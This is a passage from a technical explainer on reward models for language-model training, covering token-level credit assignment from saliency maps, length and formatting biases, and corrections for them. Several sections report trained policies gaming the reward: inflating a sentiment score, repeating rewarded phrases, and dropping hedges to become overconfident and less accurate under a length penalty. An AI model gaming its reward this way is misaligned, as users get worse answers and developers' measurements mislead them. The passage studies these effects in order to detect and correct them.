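A mean over all replies combines how bright a token is with how often it occurs, so a new trick in 1% of replies will rank low. A second list, averaged only over the replies that contain each token, would show it earlier. That list will be noisy, so it helps to require a minimum number of occurrences, as Ebert and colleagues did.

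The gap between the two reward columns can grow even when nothing is wrong, because "thanks" is a real part of politeness and removing it should lower the score. The human ratings show whether there is a problem. They have to cover quality as well as style, since raters in Su and colleagues' experiment gave the repeated phrases high marks for style.

### Paying tokens according to the map

Saliency maps can be used in training as well as for inspecting the reward. Several methods use them to give tokens in the same response different amounts of credit instead of equal credit.

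Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a policy to rewrite sentences in another style, for example to make an informal sentence formal. They used attention weights from a BERT style classifier. BERT has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so the researchers removed each head's top tokens from a set of sentences and chose the head whose removals changed the classifier's score most. If $P$ is the probability of the desired style, the style reward for token $t$ is

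$$r_t = m_t\,(P - 0.5)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for the tokens with the highest attention and 0 for the others. The remaining tokens earn a reward for preserving the content of the original sentence, and all tokens earn one for fluency.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, measure each token's contribution by leaving tokens out. They use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the tokens of a response one at a time in a random order, keeping each in its proper place and leaving blanks for the rest. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the reward model's score when that token is added, over all possible orders:

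$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $B$ is the set of tokens already present when $i$ arrives, and $v$ is the score of the partial text. Shapley values avoid the double counting that deletion causes when a classifier rewards "could" and "please" only as a pair. If the pair is worth 0.4, whichever word arrives second adds 0.4, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2.

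A response with $N$ tokens has $2^N$ partial texts, far too many to score. For longer responses, Cao and colleagues therefore assign values to phrases or whole sentences instead of tokens, and use an approximation that needs on the order of $N^2$ scores. The policy receives each value when it finishes the corresponding token, phrase or sentence. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the reward arrives this way, and the rest comes at the end of the response.

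Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, start with values from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and from LIME. They turn the values into shares with softmax and mix them with the undivided reward, using weights that sum to one. To choose the weights, they run 25 short training trials. After each trial, they use a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next weights to try.

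Two methods from 2026 use gradients, which require only one backward pass. *Grad2Reward* gives token $t$ the reward $r_t = a_t R$, where $R$ is the reward for the response and the shares $a_t$ come from applying softmax to gradient times embedding. P2T (process-to-token), the method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, adjusts the reward $R_s$ for each reasoning step according to the influence of each token. The influence $I_i$ estimates the effect of replacing the token with padding, a token that normally fills unused space:

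$$I_i = g_i\cdot(e_i - e_{pad}), \qquad r_i = R_s\,(1 + 0.5\,w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the token's share of the total absolute influence in its step. Every token in a good step receives the step's reward, and influential tokens receive up to 50% more. In a bad step, influential tokens receive the largest penalties. P2T adds these amounts to the ordinary credit for a correct final answer.

The table shows one main comparison for each method. GRPO here gives every token in a response equal credit.

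| Source | Compared with | Measure | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Estimating credit by completing partial texts | Successful formality rewrites, rated by people | 17% | 40% |
| Cao and colleagues | Whole reward at the end | Sentiment score of film reviews | 6.86 | 9.27 |
| Koo and colleagues | Whole reward at the end | Wins against the starting model, helpfulness data | 48.7% | 56.3% |
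| *Grad2Reward* | GRPO | Medical advice test (HealthBench), 1.5-billion-parameter model | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| *Unlocking Token Rewards* | GRPO | Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests | 48.0% | 53.8% |

The policy was trained to raise the sentiment score in the second row, so a higher value could reflect reward hacking. Cao and colleagues also had language models compare responses on two other tasks. The judges preferred responses from policies trained with Shapley values to those from policies trained with the reward at the end in 61.2% of comparisons for summarization and 56.3% for instruction following.

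### Whether better training means a faithful map

These gains don't prove that the maps are faithful. We would expect the policy to learn less if a method rewarded the wrong tokens, but training can also improve for several other reasons.

Spreading the reward across tokens may help even without a saliency map. Cao and colleagues tested this by dividing the reward equally among all tokens. On film reviews, this raised the score from 6.86 to 7.73, about a third of the gain from Shapley values. It made little difference on summaries and lowered the score on instruction following. The map therefore adds something, but comparing it only with a reward given at the end of the response can exaggerate its benefit.

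A map of doubtful accuracy can also improve training. Cao and colleagues show a sample film review in which attention-based credit puts much of the reward on the final full stop. Attention-based credit also can't be negative, so it can't penalize a phrase such as "disturbing to sit through", as Shapley values can. Yet Koo and colleagues found that it beat a reward given at the end of the response on their helpfulness data, with 51.4% wins against 48.7%.

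The paper's results don't follow the quality of the explanation in any obvious way. SHAP alone raised the win rate on the helpfulness data from 48.7% to 54.0%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8% on a second dataset. Mixing SHAP and LIME worked best there, at 64.8%. The search for weights selects whatever mix earns the highest validation reward, so it would select an unfaithful map if that map trained better than a faithful one.

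The results for *Grad2Reward* are hard to interpret because it credits each token with its own share of the reward plus the shares of all later tokens. Suppose a four-token reply earns a reward of 1, and the shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, with the bright word last. The credits are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the bright word gets the least. Counting later rewards makes sense because early words influence later ones, but some of the gain could come from where the credit falls in the response instead of from the accuracy of the map.

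The paper also tests shares based on the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient, and reports that both beat GRPO on all four datasets. However, the GRPO scores in that comparison are the untrained model's scores. Compared with the GRPO scores in the paper's main results, the norms do better on two datasets and worse on two. Gradient times embedding beats GRPO on all four, which is some evidence that the choice of map matters.

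P2T's paper separates the contribution of the map more clearly. Adding the step rewards without any map raised average accuracy from 48.0% to 50.6%, and dividing them among tokens raised it to 53.8%. The second gain depends on the token that stands for "nothing":

| Replacement embedding | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of the whole vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | 51.4% |
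| Marker for the end of a turn | 50.3% |

With the zero vector, the method reduces to gradient times input and loses three quarters of the gain. With the end-of-turn marker, it does slightly worse than using no map. The researchers suggest that this marker is closely tied to whether an answer is complete, which the reward model has learned to score. We would expect this pattern if more accurate maps train better policies, but nobody measured the accuracy of the four maps.

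Two other details fit less well. P2T did worse, at 52.6%, when it used the signs of the influences to reward helpful tokens and penalize harmful ones. We might expect correct signs to help, but the researchers suspect that an imbalance between positive and negative values within a step caused the drop. The bonuses are also small. In a step of 100 tokens, the average share is 0.01, so the average token earns 0.5% more than the step's reward, and a token with ten times that share earns 5% more. Differences this small seem unlikely to add 3.2 points unless the shares are concentrated in a few tokens.

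A better control would shuffle the shares among the tokens of each response. The policy would then receive the same mixture of large and small rewards, but on the wrong tokens. If it learned just as well, the gain could not come from the map's accuracy. If it learned less, the map would contain useful information about the reward, though it could still be wrong about particular words. A planted shortcut tests more directly whether the map identifies the right words.

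### Optimising a flawed map

Training on a faithful map doesn't fix a faulty reward. The Shapley values of a response add up to its total score, so using them as token rewards leaves that total unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove that the best possible policy is therefore also unchanged. If the reward model gives high scores to replies that end in "I like him", the best policy still ends its replies that way. A faithful map would concentrate the credit on that phrase, and the policy might learn to write it sooner.

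If the map is wrong but the total reward stays the same, the policy can't gain overall by writing words that merely look important. The proof covers only the policy that training would ideally reach, so misplaced credit could still make training slower or less stable, and a policy trained for a limited time may never get close to the ideal one.

Methods that don't preserve the total have a further problem, because the map becomes part of what the policy optimises. In the attention-based method of Upadhyay and colleagues, each token's update depends only on that token's own reward. In a sentence with a style probability of 0.9, a token that attracts the chosen head's attention earns a style reward of 0.4, whether or not it raised the probability. Removing tokens from ordinary sentences showed that the head's attention was a good guide to which tokens affect the probability, but this may stop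 being true as the policy's sentences change.

Gradient maps carry a similar risk. Wang and colleagues showed that a classifier can keep its predictions while stop words come to dominate its gradients. If a policy earned extra reward for tokens with large gradients, it could learn to use words that have little effect on the score. None of the five papers reports this, but their measures of success might not detect it.

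A map that helps set the reward is also a poor choice for monitoring training. If the method wrongly favours a word, the policy may use the word more, and the log will show it as bright, as if it deserved the credit. The log should therefore use maps from a different method and include tests that delete or replace the most frequent bright words. For example, if P2T sets the rewards, the log could use LIME, which doesn't depend on gradients.

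## Large preference-trained reward models

The politeness classifier learned a single style from labelled requests. Developers of large language models more often take the reward from a model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Politeness, accuracy, length and layout can all affect its score, and the training data don't record which of them made people choose a response. Such a reward model is usually a transformer with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and its input includes the prompt.

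### Learning from pairs

For a prompt $x$, write $y^w$ for the preferred response, $y^l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, $\sigma(2)=0.88$ and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

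The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could add any amount $b(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt $x$ without changing its loss. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. Saliency maps of the response are unaffected, because $b(x)$ doesn't depend on the response and adds nothing to the derivatives for its tokens. But $b(x)$ does change the derivatives for the prompt's tokens, so two reward models that agree on every comparison can have very different maps of the prompt. Differentiating the difference between the scores of two responses to that prompt removes this effect, because $b(x)$ cancels.

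The loss also turns a mild imbalance in the data into a fixed bonus. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people preferred the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. Suppose the figure is 60% and a reward model can use only which response is longer. It minimizes its loss by giving the longer response a bonus of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points. A real reward model can also use the content, but length remains a useful cue when the content is hard to judge.

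### A score from the last position

A transformer computes a vector for every token in every layer. In a decoder, only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole response. The reward model takes the last layer's vector $h$ at that position and computes the score as a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, $r = w \cdot h + b$.

As with the politeness classifier, one backward pass gives a derivative for every input token. The score has no upper limit, so it doesn't saturate. Attribution is harder, though, because responses run to hundreds of tokens and some of the cues that affect the score don't belong to any single token.

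### Length in a 300-token response

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token to its score for the content, so a 300-token response gets 3 points for its length. A small change to an embedding doesn't change the number of tokens, so the length bonus has a derivative of zero at every position, and both derivative saliency and gradient times input miss it. Integrated gradients also misses it if its baseline has the same number of positions. The method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* misses it too, because swapping a token for padding keeps the sequence the same length.

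A real network might measure length by collecting a small signal from each token's embedding, and gradient times input could then correctly give every token 0.01. But if a two-token polite opening is worth 0.5 points, each of its tokens gets 0.25 and looks 25 times as bright as the rest. Length would appear only as a faint tint over the whole text, even though it contributes six times as much to the score as the opening. The network could also get the length from token positions. Llama models, for example, encode position inside the attention layers, so a derivative with respect to the embeddings doesn't measure its effect.

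Deleting one token doesn't help much either, because the effect of the missing word can easily hide the 0.01 change. A better test compares a 100-token and a 300-token response with the same content, whose scores would differ by 2 points in this example.

Formatting is easier to find on a map. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) studies five surface cues: the numbers of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks (which mark bold text), and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt. An exclamation mark is usually its own token, so a map can show it. If ten bold phrases together earn 1 point, each of the 20 markers gets only about 0.05, but summing their signed values recovers the full point. Prompt overlap is a ratio, so adding any word that isn't in the prompt lowers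 it, whatever the word means.

### Attribution to components in reward-lens

Another approach is to look inside the network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that divides a reward model's score among its internal components. It doesn't attribute the score to tokens. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, called an MLP, and each part adds a vector to a running total. If we treat the final normalization step as part of $w$, the score is a sum of their contributions:

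$$r = w\cdot h_{embed} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the vectors that layer $\ell$'s attention and MLP add at the last position. A component's attribution is its term in this sum.

Nadaf compared this with *patching*, in which the library runs the reward model on the preferred response but replaces one component's output with that component's output for the rejected response. The change in the score measures how much the component matters for that pair of responses.

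The experiment used two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. Each has 32 layers and therefore 64 components. For one pair of responses in each of three categories, Nadaf ranked the components by the size of their attribution and by the size of their patching effect, then computed the rank correlation.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
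| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The two methods clearly give different results about which components matter. But each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the values could be quite different for other pairs, as Nadaf acknowledges.

For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), while patching had the largest effects in the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention part (6.09). Much of this difference arises because attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector. The first layer may add little directly, but all later layers work on its output, so changing it can change everything that follows.

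Nadaf attributes the small patching effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate. Redundancy can't fully explain the last MLP's small effect, because no later layer can compensate for it. The last MLP may add about the same amount to both responses' scores.

These correlations don't show whether token gradients rank tokens correctly. A token's gradient follows every path from its embedding to the score, including the influence of early layers on later ones, which component attribution leaves out. In the planted-shortcut experiments, the accuracy of token gradients varied with the architecture.

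A direct test would replace the tokens of a 300-token response one at a time with a neutral token, run the reward model on each of the 300 variants, and compare the changes in score with the gradient's estimates. Repeating this on a few hundred responses would give the token-level counterpart of Nadaf's correlations.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Another way to learn which words a reward model favours is to score all of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the complete answer, which meant about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The method requires no derivatives, and researchers don't have to guess in advance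 which words the model favours.

Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. One scored "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" highly and scored slurs and words for violence lowest. The other scored "freedom" and "opportunity" highly, and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals". The researchers suggest that words for minority groups often occur in the unsafe responses that people reject, so the reward model learns to penalize the words themselves. The word "help" could have become associated with politeness in a similar way.

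The scores also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked for the "worst thing ever", negative words tended to score higher. They also report that reward models favour common words, but this evidence is mixed. For the "best thing ever", all ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words, but only two still did after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. For the "worst thing ever", the same control raised the number from seven to eight.

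In a further test, the models ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that internet users had also compared in pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between models and 0.29 between models and people. We can therefore learn little about one reward model by auditing another, even one trained for a similar purpose.

We could adapt the method to style by putting every vocabulary token into the gap in "yes ___ i will take care of it". This would measure each token's exact effect on the reward for that reply and might reveal a rewarded word nobody thought to test. Most words don't fit the gap, though, so many of the highest scores might come from text a policy would rarely write. One-token changes also can't show whether the reward model favours long answers or lists.

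### Reading the score after each prefix

A decoder computes a vector at every position, so we could also apply the reward head after each token and watch the score change. This doesn't work with an ordinary reward model, because training uses only the score at the last position and barely constrains the earlier ones. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how often the score halfway through a response identified the one that people preferred. In a standard reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the halfway score did so 51.1% of the time, close to chance (50%), compared with 92.6% for the final score.

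Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the loss. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score. For each response, the added terms are

$$0.01\sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_K)^2 \;+\; 0.1\sum_{k\ge1}(r_{k-1}-r_k)^2$$

The first pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls it towards the next. Both treat the later score as a fixed target during training, so only the earlier score adapts. The average minimizes squared error, so if half the training responses with a given beginning end with a score of 4 and half with 0, the best score for that beginning is 2. The intermediate score therefore becomes an estimate of the final score given the text so far.

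With these terms, accuracy at the halfway point rose to 84.7% for the Llama model, and accuracy at the end stayed at 92.5%. The method helped some small models less. For one with 1.7 billion parameters, halfway accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

Each token gets a signed number, the change in score from the previous position, and these numbers add up to the final score. In one example, the response to a prompt for the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct.

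Unlike the values on a saliency map, these numbers measure how much a token changes the expected score, so a predictable token gets little credit even if the reward depends on it. If "you" almost always follows "thank", then "thank" gets nearly all the credit for the phrase.

Prefix scores can reveal a length preference. Suppose the reward model that adds 0.01 per token has seen 99 tokens that look like the start of a 300-token response. Length then contributes 3 points to the expected score. If the response ends at the next token, that contribution drops to 1. The prefix scores therefore fall by 2 points at the end of the response, where a saliency map shows nothing.

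The estimates are approximate and assume that responses continue as they did in the training data. Someone auditing an existing reward model would also have to retrain it with the new terms, and the retrained model might not reward exactly the same things as the original.

### From rewarding length to penalizing it

RM-Bench measures how much length and formatting outweigh correctness in reward models' scores. It has three versions of each correct and incorrect response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as lists and bold text. In the Easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more formatted. In the Normal comparisons, both responses have the same style, and in the Hard comparisons, the incorrect response is longer or more formatted. A reward model that judged only content would have about the same accuracy on all three.

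Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with the standard loss. It chose the correct response in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each question, they made a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at preferring the concise correct answer to the incorrect one, but it often preferred the wordy correct answer to the incorrect one. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and the researchers conclude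 that such efforts can overcorrect.

Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had a similar effect, lowering the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests whether a reward model prefers longer responses, using pairs of chatbot responses that people compared. In each pair, people preferred the shorter response, and the other is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much Markdown. This is a good test for a bias toward longer responses, but a reward model that always favours the shorter response would get every pair right, so the test has to be run alongside pairs in which people preferred the longer one.

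### Correcting the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character or token. Shinoda and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 per character for comparison, which lowers the reward of a 300-token response by about 1.2 points if tokens average four characters. Like the length bonus, the penalty has zero derivative with respect to every embedding, so gradient maps of the reward are identical before and after the correction, even though the correction can change the ranking of responses.

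Fein and colleagues instead remove length from the final vector. They average $h$ over wordy answers and over concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $p$. They then remove the part of each response's vector that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p, \qquad r' = r-(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

The second equation follows because the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If $w\cdot p = 0.5$ and $p\cdot h = 4$, the correction removes 2 points. The correction is one number for the whole response, which suits a property that no token has by itself.

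The method reduced the biases for length, expressed uncertainty and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. It did not work well on sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) or on a preference for particular language models' writing styles. The researchers conclude that a single direction describes these more complex biases poorly.

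A direction named for one concept can also capture other properties. Nadaf added directions for six concepts to the internal vectors of the Skywork model and measured the change in score. The verbosity, confidence and hedging directions all raised the score, even though confidence and hedging are close to opposites. The directions may share some other property that the reward model scores highly.

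Shinoda and colleagues look for single neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of the five surface cues. They set these neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median activity. Wang and colleagues instead reweight the training pairs. They estimate how increasing each pair's weight would affect the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, then retrain with weights chosen to improve Hard at the expense of Easy. The table shows the accuracy of both approaches on RM-Bench, alongside two methods that correct only for length.

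| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, length trend removed by regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, neurons set to median | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
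| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted by difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

Removing the length trend by regression gave FsfairX its highest Hard accuracy, but Easy accuracy fell to 20 points below that. The correction appears to have replaced a preference for long, formatted responses with one for short, plain ones. Shinoda and colleagues' neuron method hardly changed FsfairX's results on this test and raised a smaller reward model's Hard accuracy by only about two points, although they say the method avoids this kind of trade-off.

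Their results for trained policies are more favourable. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 51.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when trained on preferences from the edited FsfairX, compared with 49.7% for the unedited one and 46.9% with the character penalty. But when the measure was adjusted for response length, the penalty did best, with 44.0% against 39.5% for the neuron edit and 37.8% for no correction. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether extra length counts as a fault.

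An advantage of reweighting is that people can read the training pair each weight applies to. Correcting by difficulty alone caused a collapse on harmless questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this collapse to a small class of pairs and confirmed it by removing them. They used losses on RM-Bench to choose the weights, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell 1.4 points with the simpler weights and 4.3 with the finer ones.

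Another option is to reward what a response should have instead of penalizing what it shouldn't. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. The reconstruction should be worse if the response is padded or off topic. In 87.7% of tests, the decoder gave a better score to an original response than to a rewrite with the same facts in a different style. Using this signal in training raised accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the general test, from 83.2% to 86.8%. But a refusal to answer a dangerous question can look off topic, so the researchers switch the signal off when it disagrees too strongly with the human preference.

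### Pressure on another bias

A correction can succeed on the feature it targets and still leave the policy worse off. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, with a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r = r-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiments used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At $\lambda = 8$, a response loses 0.08 points per token. The table compares the policies trained with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) with those trained with the largest penalty ($\lambda = 8$).

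| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage.

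The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*. It likely happens because reward models already score hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" low, and a length penalty lowers the reward further for the tokens they take up, so the policy learns to drop them.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the pressure elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses but different starting policies. Training succeeds in one case and fails in others, because the starting policy determines which high-scoring responses training can easily reach. Saliency maps of the test responses would be the same in all four cases, because they depend only on the reward model and the responses.

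The remedy is to measure how a policy behaves under the corrected reward. The researchers recommend doing this with at least two starting policies, either through a short training run or by sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. They would record length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they reviewed reports enough of these measurements to show that a correction removed a bias instead of moving it.

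### When people want longer answers

People often prefer longer answers, though all these corrections treat a preference for length as a fault. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for the model that wrote each response, its position on the screen and eleven other features of its text. Length was the strongest correlate of the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 1.9 points for lists and headings.

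People also perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. They may have been right, because a longer answer has room for more information, or length itself may have created the impression. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary length while keeping the information fixed. The data are also from late 2023, and the median response had only 57 words. A preference for longer responses in that data doesn't imply that people want the 477-word mathematics answers that Fein and colleagues tested.

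The preference varied with the request and the person. Length was more strongly associated with ratings when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. The association was weaker for people who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even when that feedback came from earlier conversations. People's general priorities, such as how much they valued factual or helpful answers, did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

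A fixed penalty can't adjust to this variation. It deducts as many points for detail that someone asked for as for padding of the same length. It can even penalize the style that the reward is meant to encourage. "Could you please move your car?" is three words longer than "Move your car.", so with a penalty of 0.08 per token, the polite version loses about a quarter of a point more.

We can test whether a reward model treats length as people do by writing a short and a long answer to the same question, both correct. We then score both answers with "answer in one sentence" added to the prompt, and again with "explain in detail". If the long answer scores higher under both instructions, the reward model favours length even when the user has asked for brevity. If the short answer scores higher under both, a correction for length bias has probably gone too far. Without either instruction, which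 answer is better depends on what the extra words add, so people who know the subject should rate both, along with a third answer that is as long as the long one but only repeats itself. If the reward model scores the repetitive answer above the short one and the raters don't, it is rewarding length itself.
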